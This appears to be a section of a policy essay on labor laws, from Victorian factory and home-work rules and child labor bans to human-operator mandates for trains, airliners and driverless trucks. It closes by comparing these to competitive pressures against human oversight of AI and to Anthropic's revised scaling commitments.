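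An Act of 1878 left women's hours unlimited in homes where only family members worked, so an employer could send a woman home at the end of her legal day with trousers to finish. Parliament restricted this in 1895, but an inspector who found her sewing at night would have had to prove who gave her the trousers and when.

It is hard to say how much of this work moved because of the law. Home work was much older than the factory Acts, and it saved employers rent and heating with or without regulation. Marx expected that extending the law to workshops and homes would eventually push work the other way, into factories, because he thought these workplaces could compete with factories only through unlimited hours and very low pay.

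The Trade Boards Act of 1909 set minimum wages through boards in four trades. The University of Warwick's *What were trade boards?* lists these as chainmaking, lace finishing, paper box making, and ready-made and wholesale bespoke tailoring. Each board had equal numbers of employers and workers, plus government appointees. Winston Churchill, the minister responsible, told the Commons that in such trades "the good employer is undercut by the bad."

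The minimum applied wherever the work was done, so an employer could not escape it by sending work home. It was also easier to check than hours. If the minimum was 3 pence an hour and an ordinary worker needed two hours to finish a pair of trousers, the employer had to pay at least 6 pence a pair. An inspector could compare that rate with the employer's books without visiting workers' homes, although the two sides could still argue about how long an ordinary worker needed.

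The chainmaking board set a minimum of two and a half pence an hour, about double what many women earned. Employers in Cradley Heath, near Birmingham, persuaded many of the women to sign forms that postponed the increase for six months, as the Act allowed. Hundreds refused to sign, and the employers agreed to pay only after a ten-week dispute in 1910. The historian R. H. Tawney studied the trade a few years later and found higher earnings and little sign of lost jobs, but he supported minimum wages and trade was good at the time. The Act initially covered fewer than a quarter of a million workers.

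### The New York tenements

In the 1880s many New York families made cigars in their tenement apartments. Cigar makers who worked in shops wanted to end this competition. Their union persuaded the state to ban cigar making in tenements in 1883, and again in 1884 after the courts rejected the first law. According to a lower court's opinion in *In re Jacobs*, the second law covered only buildings with more than three families in New York and Brooklyn. Manufacturers could therefore have moved the work to smaller houses or across the river to New Jersey.

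Police arrested a cigar maker named Jacobs two days after New York passed a law against making cigars in tenement homes. A lower court released him later that year, and in January 1885 the state's highest court upheld his release and struck down the law. The judges doubted that the law had much to do with health. Judge Earle wrote in *In re Jacobs* that he could not see how forcing a cigar maker "from his home and its hallowed associations" would help him. Jacobs had a whole floor to himself, and the court noted that the smell of tobacco did not leave his workroom. Most tenement families had much less space. The ruling was unanimous, and other courts cited it hundreds of times, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jacobs, In Re 98 N.Y. 98 (1885)*.

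Furner, in *The Jacobs Era in U.S. Labor Standards Law and Regulation, 1885-1898*, describes the decision as a bitter disappointment to many cigar makers. Samuel Gompers, one of their leaders, later wrote that the union used strikes to win what it had lost in court. New York turned to licensing tenement work, and in 1913 it banned the home production of food, dolls and children's clothing.

Home workers gained a right to the federal minimum wage in 1938, but the government could not tell how long they worked. In the early 1940s the Labor Department therefore banned most home work in seven trades, including women's clothing, gloves and jewelry. In 1945 the Supreme Court accepted that the department could not enforce the minimum wage in these trades without a ban. In the 1980s women in Vermont who knitted at home campaigned against the rule because it took away work they could combine with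 raising children. The government lifted most of the bans and required employers to obtain certificates instead, but it kept the ban on making women's clothing at home.

### India's 1986 child labor law

India's Child Labour (Prohibition and Regulation) Act of 1986 barred children under 14 from a list of occupations that included mining, construction, and making matches and hand-rolled cigarettes. It largely exempted farming and let families employ their own children in family businesses. Some factories responded by giving adults work to take home to their children, according to a Human Rights Watch report cited in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2015).

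Bharadwaj and colleagues used national surveys from 1983, 1987–88 and 1993–94 to track children's work. They first compared children aged 10 to 13, whom the law covered, with those aged 14 to 17. The younger group became 2.6 percentage points more likely to work relative to the older group. Child labor was falling across India, so this mostly means that it fell less among the children the law was supposed to protect.

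But older children may have been leaving work for other reasons, such as better secondary schools, so the researchers also compared children of the same age whose siblings differed in age. A 12-year-old with an 11-year-old brother might live in a family that depended on wages the ban had reduced, while one whose only brother was 15 probably did not. Among children aged 10 to 13, having a sibling who was also aged 10 to 13 raised the chance of working by 0.9 percentage points after the ban, about 8 percent of the earlier rate. Among children aged 6 to 9, the increase was 0.4 points, about a quarter of a very low rate.

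Children's wages also fell by 7.8 percent relative to adults' wages, which fits an earlier theory by the economist Kaushik Basu. Suppose a family needs 100 rupees a week to live on. The parents earn 80 and one child earns 20. After a ban, the child's employer expects to lose 5 rupees a week to fines or bribes and cuts the child's pay to 15. The family is now 5 rupees short, so a second child has to start work. Fines so large and certain that nobody would hire a child would prevent this, though the family would be poorer still.

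Enforcement in India was much less strict than that. The minimum fine was 10,000 rupees, but a newspaper reported in 1994 that a false certificate of age cost 100 rupees. From 2002 to 2008, inspectors made more than 3 million visits and found about 163,000 violations, which led to about 8,700 convictions. In the sibling comparison, child work increased only in states that later had more inspections relative to the number of children in banned work. The theory predicts this pattern if inspections raise the cost of hiring children without stopping it.

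The researchers had only one detailed survey from before the ban, so they could not properly check whether trends in the groups already differed. When they compared only 13- and 14-year-olds, the effect was small and not statistically significant. Very few children had a recorded wage. Only 8 to 10 percent of working children were in banned occupations, so if the law caused the whole effect, it must also have made employers in other occupations more cautious. The researchers think it did, because the law also restricted children's hours in jobs that stayed legal.

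The conclusions about family welfare became weaker over time. In the abstract of a 2013 version of *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation*, Bharadwaj and colleagues reported that the ban left households worse off in spending, food and assets. In the abstract of another version, they reported no economically meaningful change in assets or calories.

Most studies of other countries have not found that bans increase child labor. Brazil raised its minimum working age from 14 to 16 in 1998. Piza, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *The Short- and Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban*, found that paid work among urban boys fell by 35 percent, mainly because fewer worked informally. An earlier version, *The Short- And Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban* (2022), reports no overall effect on the children the law covered, so the result for urban boys does not represent the whole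 country. When Mexico raised its minimum age from 14 to 15, the share of affected children who worked fell by 1.2 percentage points, or 16 percent, and more of them enrolled in school.

Bolivia loosened its child labor law in 2014, letting children work from the age of 10 under certain conditions. It also gave working children the same rights as adult workers and more than doubled child labor inspections. *Reducing child labour* (Lakdawala, Martínez and Vera-Cossio, 2025) found that children under 14 became almost 4 percentage points less likely to work, a fall of about 22 percent. The fall was largest near labor ministry offices and in fixed workplaces, and it disappeared after the government reversed the main changes in 2018. Informal firms apparently stopped hiring young children to avoid attracting inspectors, but the children who kept working were no safer.

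The threat of inspection seems to have reduced hiring in Bolivia and wages in India. The Indian result is most plausible where many families are close to subsistence and getting caught costs employers little money, so it is much weaker evidence against bans in general.

### The children dismissed in Bangladesh

In 1992 Senator Tom Harkin introduced a bill to ban American imports of goods made by children. The bill never became law, but Bangladeshi garment factories, which depended on American buyers, began dismissing children. After Harkin reintroduced the bill in 1993, employers dismissed an estimated 50,000 children, about three-quarters of those in the industry, according to UNICEF's *State of the World's Children* (1997).

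There is good evidence that many children lost their jobs suddenly, but 50,000 is best read as a rough estimate because nobody appears to have counted the dismissals independently. ShahidulNews quotes an October 1994 press release in which the garment employers gave the same figure and blamed the Harkin bill, but they had an interest in showing that the bill did harm.

What happened to them afterwards is even less certain. UNICEF reports that follow-up visits by its staff, the ILO and local organizations found children breaking stones, hustling on the streets and working in prostitution. It does not say how many children the visitors traced, or how many were in each kind of work. The published account supports the claim that some children moved to more dangerous work, but not that most of the dismissed children became prostitutes, as writers who cite this episode sometimes imply. Bangladesh's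 labor laws applied to only about 3 percent of the workforce, according to *The evolving politics of labour standards in Bangladesh* (Kabeer, 2020), so almost any other job the children found would have fallen outside those laws.

Kabeer sees protectionism behind the bill, which had the support of American unions and whose stated concerns included American adults' jobs as well as children. Down To Earth's *Labouring Under a Ban* (1995) reported that the industry planned to dismiss its remaining child workers by October, instead of over two years, because the threat of an American import ban was still serious in mid-1995.

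That July the garment manufacturers' association, UNICEF and the ILO signed an agreement. Factories would hire no more children under 14 and would, within four months, remove those already working there, but only after a survey had identified the children and schooling was in place for them. The children would receive monthly stipends, and factories would offer their jobs to adult relatives. The three parties had wanted to let 12- to 14-year-olds combine school with light part-time work. Kabeer reports that American buyers refused, saying that Western customers would accept only factories with no children.

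The survey found 10,500 children in 1,821 factories. By October 1996 more than 4,000 were in school. Most of the children whom factories had dismissed before the agreement would not have been in the survey, so the stipends their story had prompted came too late for many of them.

The program seems to have worked within the factories. New Tactics' *Phasing Out Child Labor in the Garment Industry* reports that the share of inspected factories with child workers fell from 42.5 percent in 1995 to 4.5 percent in 2000. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Mainstreaming the Verification and Monitoring System for the Elimination of Child Labor* reports 27,923 children withdrawn from factories by 2004. That is far more than the 1995 survey found, so either the survey missed many child workers or factories kept hiring children. These figures come from organizations that ran, funded or promoted the program,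 and they do not show whether the children stayed out of other work.

### Making buyers liable for their subcontractors

One response to subcontracting is to make the company at the top of the chain pay for violations further down. In 1999, California made garment manufacturers guarantee the wages of their contractors' workers. Some brands avoided this by placing orders through an intermediary and arguing that they were not manufacturers. A 2021 law extended the liability to these brands, however many subcontractors stood in between, and banned most piece-rate pay in the industry.

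Federal investigators found violations at 85 percent of the Southern California garment firms they checked in 2016 and at 80 percent in 2022, the new law's first year. That is a small improvement, though some of the violations found in 2022 may have predated the law. Liability helps workers recover wages from a company that can pay, but somebody still has to find the workshop and prove who ordered the clothes.

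The European Union adopted a broader law in 2024 requiring large companies to look for labor abuses in their supply chains. In December 2025, before the law had taken effect, negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and to drop its common rules on civil liability. The law therefore offers no evidence yet on whether such requirements reduce abuses.

### Replacing the child's income

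If poverty sends children to work, replacing their wages should help where a ban alone does not. In VoxEU's *Why do bans increase child labour*, Bharadwaj and colleagues, who studied India, recommend cash transfers and more spending on education. They also cite an experiment in Ecuador by Eric Edmonds and Norbert Schady, in which poor mothers chosen at random received a monthly payment worth less than a fifth of what a working child typically earned. Paid work still fell by 78 percent among children who were in school when the payments began. A small payment may have been enough to delay a child's first job, which is easier than persuading a working child to quit.

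Cash transfers do not always have this effect. A program in the Philippines increased school attendance but also led some children to take paid work, apparently because the money covered only part of the cost of school and the children earned the rest.

Debt can also keep children at work. In one district of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, traders who supplied leaves for hand-rolled cigarettes also lent money to the families who rolled them at home, often with a child's labor as the only security. From 1995 a government program offered subsidized bank loans to pay off the traders, and the authorities arrested some traders. UNICEF reports that the program covered nearly 2,500 children in 49 villages but gives no figure for how many stopped working.

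### Registering home workers

By 1901 British employers in certain trades had to keep lists of their home workers and send them to the local council twice a year. The lists gave inspectors addresses to visit but did not record hours, and an employer who gave work to a middleman might not know who ended up doing it. Registration became more useful once the trade boards set a minimum rate, because an official could then ask a worker on the list what she had received for each piece.

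The ILO's Home Work Convention of 1996 calls for home workers to be treated as equally as possible with other employees, including on pay, safety and the minimum age for work. Under a recommendation adopted with it, governments should register employers of home workers, and employers should keep a record of each worker's tasks and pay. The ILO estimated that 260 million people worked from home in 2019, though many of them were self-employed and outside the convention. Little more than a dozen countries have ratified the convention, and India, Bangladesh and the United States have not.

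## What happened to laws that required human operators?

A human-operator mandate is a law requiring a person, or a minimum crew, to be present at a machine. Inspectors can easily check compliance, for example by counting the people on a train, whereas they struggle to find work that has moved into people's homes. Legislators usually gave safety as the reason for these laws, and unions often backed them to protect jobs as well. Some unions won similar rules through contracts.

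| Mandate | Who had to be present | Main reason given | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British road engines, 1865 | Three people, one walking ahead | Frightened horses | Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896 |
| American full-crew laws, early 1900s | Up to six people on longer freight trains | Accidents | State repeals, many in the 1960s and 1970s |
| Firemen on American diesel engines, 1937 | A fireman beside the engineer | A second lookout | Arbitration in 1963 and a settlement in 1972 |
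| Large American airliners, 1948 | A flight engineer as well as two pilots | Workload | A rule change in 1965 and a task force in 1981 |
| Gasoline pumps in New Jersey (1949) and Oregon (1951) | An attendant | Fire | Oregon allowed self-service in 2023; New Jersey did not |

### A man with a red flag

The Locomotive Act 1865 governed steam engines that hauled loads on British roads. Each engine needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour, or two in towns. Horses bolted at the sight of these engines, and the walker could warn riders and signal the driver to stop. Railways and the horse trade also gained from slow road engines, though that does not prove they brought about the law.

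In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag and cut the walker's minimum distance ahead of the engine to 20 yards. But the law treated a light motor car as a locomotive, so it still required a walker when the first cars reached Britain in the 1890s. A driver who could stop within a few yards had little need for a walker. In 1896, after motorists and car makers lobbied for a change, Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons. Critics later blamed the 1865 Act for holding back the British car industry, but it could have held back petrol cars for only about the last decade of its 31 years.

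### Firemen without fires

American railroad unions campaigned for full-crew laws in the early twentieth century. An Arkansas law of 1907 required six people on freight trains of more than 25 cars: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. It exempted railroads with less than 50 miles of line.

Firemen shoveled coal on steam engines. Diesel engines needed no coal, but in 1937 the railroads agreed to keep firemen on most of them. By the late 1950s diesels had almost replaced steam, and the railroads were calling the arrangement featherbedding, meaning pay for unnecessary work. The firemen's union replied that its members watched the left side of the track, checked the engines and could take over if the engineer fell ill.

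A presidential commission sided mostly with the railroads in 1962. When a national strike threatened the next year, Congress ordered binding arbitration for the first time in peacetime. The arbitrators let railroads remove firemen from about 90 percent of freight and yard jobs, and let the union choose where to keep the rest. Firemen with at least ten years' service could stay until they retired or moved on, but railroads could dismiss, with severance pay, those with less than two years' service. The award expired in 1966, and the dispute continued until 1972, when the union agreed to let the job disappear as firemen retired or became engineers.

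The award did not override state law, so trains in Arkansas still had to carry firemen. A lower court concluded that the extra crew no longer made trains significantly safer. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the law anyway, because it found the safety evidence conflicting and thought legislators should decide.

### Three pilots, two pilots, one

From 1948 a federal rule required a flight engineer on airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration began instead to set the crew for each type of aircraft according to the workload of flying it. Some airlines still flew the small Boeing 737 with three pilots because their unions insisted, although the other two could perform all but a few of the third pilot's duties.

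In 1981 the pilots' union threatened to stop work over plans to fly a new generation of jets with two pilots. President Ronald Reagan appointed a task force, and the union agreed to accept its findings. The task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely and that safety did not justify adding a third crew member. The fatal accident rate has fallen sharply since. Training, navigation and warning systems also improved, so the decline does not prove that the third crew member added nothing to safety, but any safety lost by removing the position was smaller than the gains from those improvements.

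Manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published research concluding that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that this would be as safe as flying with two pilots. The flying pilot might fall ill or become drowsy, and the resting one would need time to wake up and understand the situation. Nobody else would be there to catch the flying pilot's mistakes, or to watch the instruments during toilet breaks.

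The second pilot is harder to replace than the flight engineer was, because automation had already taken over most of the engineer's tasks, while the second pilot is there partly in case the first one fails. If a pilot became incapacitated on one flight in 100,000 and airlines made 40 million flights a year, a lone pilot would be incapacitated on 400 flights a year. With two pilots, both would be incapacitated on the same flight about once in 250 years if the two events were independent. Bad food or a loss of cabin pressure could affect both at once, so the real advantage of a second pilot is smaller.

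### Attendants at the pump

New Jersey banned self-service gasoline in 1949, after a station in Hackensack attracted customers by letting them fill their own tanks at a lower price. Competing stations supported the ban, apparently to raise their rivals' costs, while the state justified it as a precaution against fire. Oregon followed in 1951 and later added other reasons to its law, including jobs and the needs of older and disabled drivers.

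By the 2010s, drivers in every state except Oregon and New Jersey had been filling their own tanks for decades, which made it hard to argue that self-service was a serious fire risk. Oregon relaxed its rule in rural counties, suspended it during the pandemic, and in 2023 allowed self-service at up to half of a station's pumps. That left New Jersey as the only state with a general ban. Polls there have found that most drivers like having an attendant, so the law may survive because it is convenient, even if it prevents few fires.

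### Two people on every train

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (11th Cir. 2026). An engineer usually drives while a conductor manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. No federal rule set a minimum crew size until 2024.

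Regulators became concerned about smaller crews in July 2013, when an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, killing 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed. Later that year, a larger crew in North Dakota helped contain an oil fire after a collision. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, while admitting that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than larger ones.

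The FRA withdrew the proposal in 2019 because it still had no such statistics. At the same time, it tried to override state crew laws. In 2021 another appeals court ruled that the lack of data could not justify overriding the states. The FRA then proposed a minimum again, and more than 98.5 percent of about 13,500 public comments supported one. *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) required two people on most trains. The railroads sued, and in August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority quoted an earlier ruling that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee." The dissenting judge objected that the FRA had reversed itself on substantially the same data.

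So the outcome has depended largely on who bears the burden of proof. A large railroad that wants to use one-person crews must now show that they would be at least as safe as two-person crews. Smaller railroads that had used one-person crews for at least two years could keep using them, even with hazardous cargo, if they notified the FRA and met some safety conditions. In *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions*, Luczak quotes a trade editor's view that the rule doesn't forbid one-person trains but makes them extremely difficult, if not impossible, to introduce.

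Two years without a serious accident is weak evidence of safety. Suppose two-person trains have one serious accident every ten million miles, and a small railroad runs one-person trains for a million miles a year. If crew size makes no difference, the railroad has an 82 percent chance of avoiding a serious accident over two years. If one-person crews double the risk, the chance is still 67 percent.

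National accident figures do not show whether one person would be enough, because most trains had two-person crews throughout the periods measured. The FRA cited a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. Opponents of the rule cited a 27 percent fall in the overall accident rate since 2000, in remarks reproduced by the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions. A study commissioned by the railroads found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer, as FreightWaves reported in *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*.

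The FRA also relied on research into how crews share work, and on accounts from railroad workers. One former engineer described a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the front of the engine and waved the child away. Such accounts show that a second crew member can save a life, but not how often this happens or whether railroads would save more lives by spending the money on something else.

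The dissenting judge criticized the Federal Railroad Administration's cost estimate for omitting the wages that railroads would have saved with smaller crews. The majority discounted those savings, partly because the agency might approve some one-person trains, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

Unions now want a law that a future administration could not withdraw. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the Railway Safety Act, which includes a two-person crew minimum, to a large transport bill. President Donald Trump backed the act while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). Rail safety campaigners often cite the 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, but that train had three people aboard. Investigators traced the derailment to a failed wheel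 bearing, as Progressive Railroading notes in *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. The act had not passed by late November, when the senator preparing to lead the commerce committee called it a priority (Datoc and Sivak, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*, 2026).

### Drivers in driverless trucks

The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, have backed state bills to keep a person in self-driving trucks, arguing that this would protect road safety and jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Polis Vetoes Bill Restricting Self-Driving Trucks in Colorado* (2025) describes their success as limited. California's governor vetoed such bills in 2023 and 2024. Colorado's legislature passed one by 55 votes to 9 in the House and 27 to 8 in the Senate (Safety+Health, *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*), but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it in May 2025.

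Colorado legislators passed a similar bill in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026) would have required a licensed driver to ride in the truck, monitor its driving and intervene if necessary. The penalty would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each offense, reaching $512,000 for the tenth. Polis vetoed that bill too. According to the Miami Herald (2026), he had offered to accept a narrower requirement for oversized vehicles, school buses and hazardous cargo, but the bill's supporters refused.

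The transport bill in Congress makes a similar distinction. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the bill would require a human operator aboard vehicles that carry hazardous materials or mainly transport children. Other driverless trucks could run with no one aboard if their manufacturers certified that the trucks were at least as safe as those with human drivers. Sidley asks whether requiring an operator might make school buses less safe than they could be. That is possible if software becomes the better driver, but a bus driver also supervises children and can lead them out of a burning bus.

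An older federal rule favors human drivers, apparently by accident. It requires someone to put warning devices on the road around a stopped truck, which is impossible when nobody is aboard. Reason (2026) calls this a de facto ban on driverless commercial trucks. The bill would allow warning lights on the cab instead. Rep. Fong, a sponsor, presents the bill as a federal framework over state laws that require human drivers. But Sidley thinks it would leave states considerable freedom, because federal officials would have to challenge each state rule through an administrative process they have rarely used.

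The bill would not cover most driverless taxis, which leaves cities and states to argue over them. In 2025, for example, New York City allowed Waymo to test its cars only with a trained person behind the wheel, and Boston city councilors proposed requiring a human safety operator in driverless taxis.

### Contracts on the docks

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won limits on automation through a contract instead of a law. They struck for three days in October 2024 and in February 2025 ratified a new contract that runs until September 2030. It bars fully automated terminals and equipment that works without human involvement, and requires union jobs for some new semi-automated equipment.

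The East Coast dockworkers' contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, so none of them can undercut the others by automating fully. West Coast ports have a different contract, which allows more automation. Dockworkers there had agreed in 1960 to let employers bring in new machinery in return for pension money and guaranteed earnings. That agreement compensated workers for the change, while the newer East Coast contract also tries to keep people doing the work.

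### Present, but with nothing to do

Laws that require a human operator are easier to enforce than rules about what the operator does. In October 2009, the two pilots of a Northwest Airlines flight flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis while using their laptops. The aircraft had its full legal crew, but the autopilot required no input from them for most of the flight.

People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, about 65 percent followed it, although reliable instruments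 showed the advice was wrong.

Adding a second person may not solve this. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, two-person crews made about as many of these errors as people working alone. A conductor might still notice a child on the track or help an engineer who has had a heart attack, but two people who trust the same screen can make the same mistake. In another of the group's experiments, people checked the aid more carefully when they expected to have to justify their accuracy. Giving the person a definite responsibility may therefore help more than adding a colleague.

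Some people are present without any power to intervene. In May 2025, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat of its self-driving trucks in Texas at the truck manufacturer's request, but said the observer would not operate the truck. A law that required only a person in the cab would treat this observer the same as a driver ready to brake. Similarly, a platform could satisfy a weak reading of Convention 193 with a reviewer who only clicks "confirm."

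The American train rule partly addresses the problem. A train with only one person aboard must have an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm if the engineer does nothing for a while and stops the train if the inactivity continues. An alerter can detect that an engineer has fallen asleep, but not that an engineer is pressing a button while thinking about something else. For larger crews, the rule apparently doesn't require the second person to be in the same cab as the engineer. The engineers' union, BLET, wants Congress to require a certified engineer and a certified conductor because, it says, the current rule protects "a number" more than the skilled work.

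### Unneeded jobs or a capacity to intervene?

Critics of these laws can point to the railroad fireman, who stayed on diesel engines for decades after his main task had disappeared. The National Taxpayers Union likewise objects to the new train rule, arguing that one-person crews already run safely. Supporters reply that a crew member who does nothing useful on most trips may still be essential in a rare emergency. The accidents a second person prevents are much harder to count than the wages a railroad would save with a smaller crew.

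The critics have the better case where a machine has taken over the person's tasks and the person adds little as a backup. They were probably right about the third pilot on a 737. The case for requiring a second pilot on long flights is much stronger, because the European research identified specific emergencies that one pilot cannot handle in current cockpits. The evidence on whether freight trains need a second person aboard is too thin to settle the matter, so there is a reasonable case for making railroads justify smaller crews one operation at a time, provided regulators do approve the safe ones.

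Governments and employers can also protect workers without keeping every job. The 1963 arbitrators let long-serving firemen stay, and the West Coast dockworkers took a share of the savings from new machinery. Such terms make it easier to judge the safety argument separately, because fewer people would lose their livelihoods if it failed.

But eliminating a job can also eliminate the training that prepares people to take over. Many locomotive engineers had trained as firemen, so railroads needed another way to train engineers once the firemen were gone. Even operators who stay at the machine can lose their skills without practice. Airlines regularly test pilots in simulators on emergencies that most will never face. A truck driver who once passed the test for a commercial license may no longer be able to take control after a year of watching the truck drive itself.

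## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

A law can keep a driver in a self-driving truck, but firms and governments also use AI for decisions that involve no such clearly defined job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition could remove people from most of these decisions. A company that insists on strict human oversight will act more slowly than rivals that let AI systems choose investments and suppliers, and it may eventually go out of business, much like a mill owner who alone adopted a ten-hour day.

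Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will answer less to their citizens as they come to need them less, a harm that is harder to see than exhausted mill workers. Governments have schooled their people and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to spend some of their AI profits on weakening the rules that restrict AI, much as mill owners lobbied for a friendlier commission in 1833.

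In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper written with AI assistance, Dasdan (2025) treats long working hours and the AI race as the same kind of coordination failure, and considers AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. But the comparison with working hours is less discouraging than Dasdan suggests. According to the paper, annual working hours in industrial countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, although firms competed throughout.

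### Ten firms and their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* gives the comparison a mathematical form. In its model, workers are also customers. A firm that automates a task saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The displaced worker then spends less, and the industry loses *l* in sales. If *N* equal firms share the market, each bears only *l*/*N* of this loss, so a firm automates whenever *s* is greater than *l*/*N*.

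Suppose a task costs 4 in wages or 3 with AI, so the saving, *s*, is 1. The displaced worker used to spend three-quarters of the wage on the industry's products and finds no other income, so the industry's lost sales, *l*, are 3. If ten firms share that loss equally, the one that automates saves 1 and loses 0.3 in sales, a gain of 0.7. The other nine lose 2.7 in total, so the industry loses 2. If every firm automates one such task, each saves 1 but loses 3 in sales, leaving it 2 worse off.

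| Change in one firm's profit | It keeps the worker | It automates the task |
|---|---:|---:|
| No other firm automates | 0 | +0.7 |
| Six others automate | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| All nine others automate | −2.7 | −2.0 |

Automating is better by 0.7 in every row, so a non-binding agreement fails. Suppose four firms agree to hold back while the other six automate. Each of the four loses 1.8, slightly less than the 2 it would lose if nobody held back. But a member that breaks the agreement loses only 1.1. The other members may not notice, because they cannot see how a rival organizes its work. Automation is also expensive to reverse, so a threat to retaliate does little good once a firm has dismissed its staff.

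Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, who built the model, favor a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes other firms. Here the tax would be 2.7, which would turn the firm's gain of 0.7 into a loss of 2. A universal basic income would leave the gain unchanged, and a tax on profits would shrink it but never make it negative. A tax authority could also demand payroll and purchasing records that a firm would never show its rivals.

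The owners' shared interest in restraint depends on the price of AI. If AI cost 0.5 per task instead of 3, each firm would save 3.5 and lose 3 when all automated, so the owners would come out ahead, though their former workers would not. In the fuller version of the model, where each further task is harder to automate, firms still automate more than is good for them as a group, but they would no longer want a complete ban.

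The model is about jobs and demand and barely covers control. The tax would fall heavily on a company that automated all its routine work, even if its directors kept making the decisions. It would not apply to a company that kept all its staff but let software direct them, though that company may have given up more control.

### One company's attempt at restraint

Anthropic's pause commitment is a useful test of whether one competitor can hold back alone, although it concerned building AI, not delegating decisions to it. From 2023 the company said it would stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Instead of a fine, the commitment in effect relied on the embarrassment a company would feel if it fell short. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies and led the 2026 revision, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*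 that this was why the commitments did not have to be ironclad.

Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, mainly because of competition. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show the risk was low. Longer studies, including a laboratory trial, did not clearly show the risk was high, and more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Factory inspectors had similar difficulty determining children's ages before England registered births.

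The old commitment was always conditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Under that policy Anthropic was like a mill that runs ten hours a day until a competitor runs twelve, whereas now it is more like a mill that promises to switch to ten hours once its competitors do, although Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

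Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if the company has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. France's ratification of the hours convention similarly depended on its rivals. If every developer waits for evidence that all the others are safe, none has to act first. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions hold.

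*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's policy change, reports that many close observers saw the change as a broken promise, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would weaken their own policies, and thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if collective action was really the problem. They still preferred an open change to a promise the company would not have kept.

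In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accused the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation." The lobbying charge resembles Marvel's account of the 1833 Act. A developer that already pays for safeguards would lose least from a law requiring them, but the law could still be good.

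The test is imperfect because Anthropic gave up the commitment before it had to keep it. According to its policy, no responsible developer had yet had to pause while others went ahead. But the episode shows that a promise is a weak common minimum standard when the company that made it can rewrite it. Anthropic published three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

Later that year, Anthropic did hold back a little. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months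 apart. The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to be ruinous.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) that cites Reuters. The company is therefore willing to wait about four to six times as long if its rivals must wait too. This is roughly what one would expect of a mill owner who can afford to close a few minutes early alone but needs a law to close an hour early.

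### Who would enforce a limit?

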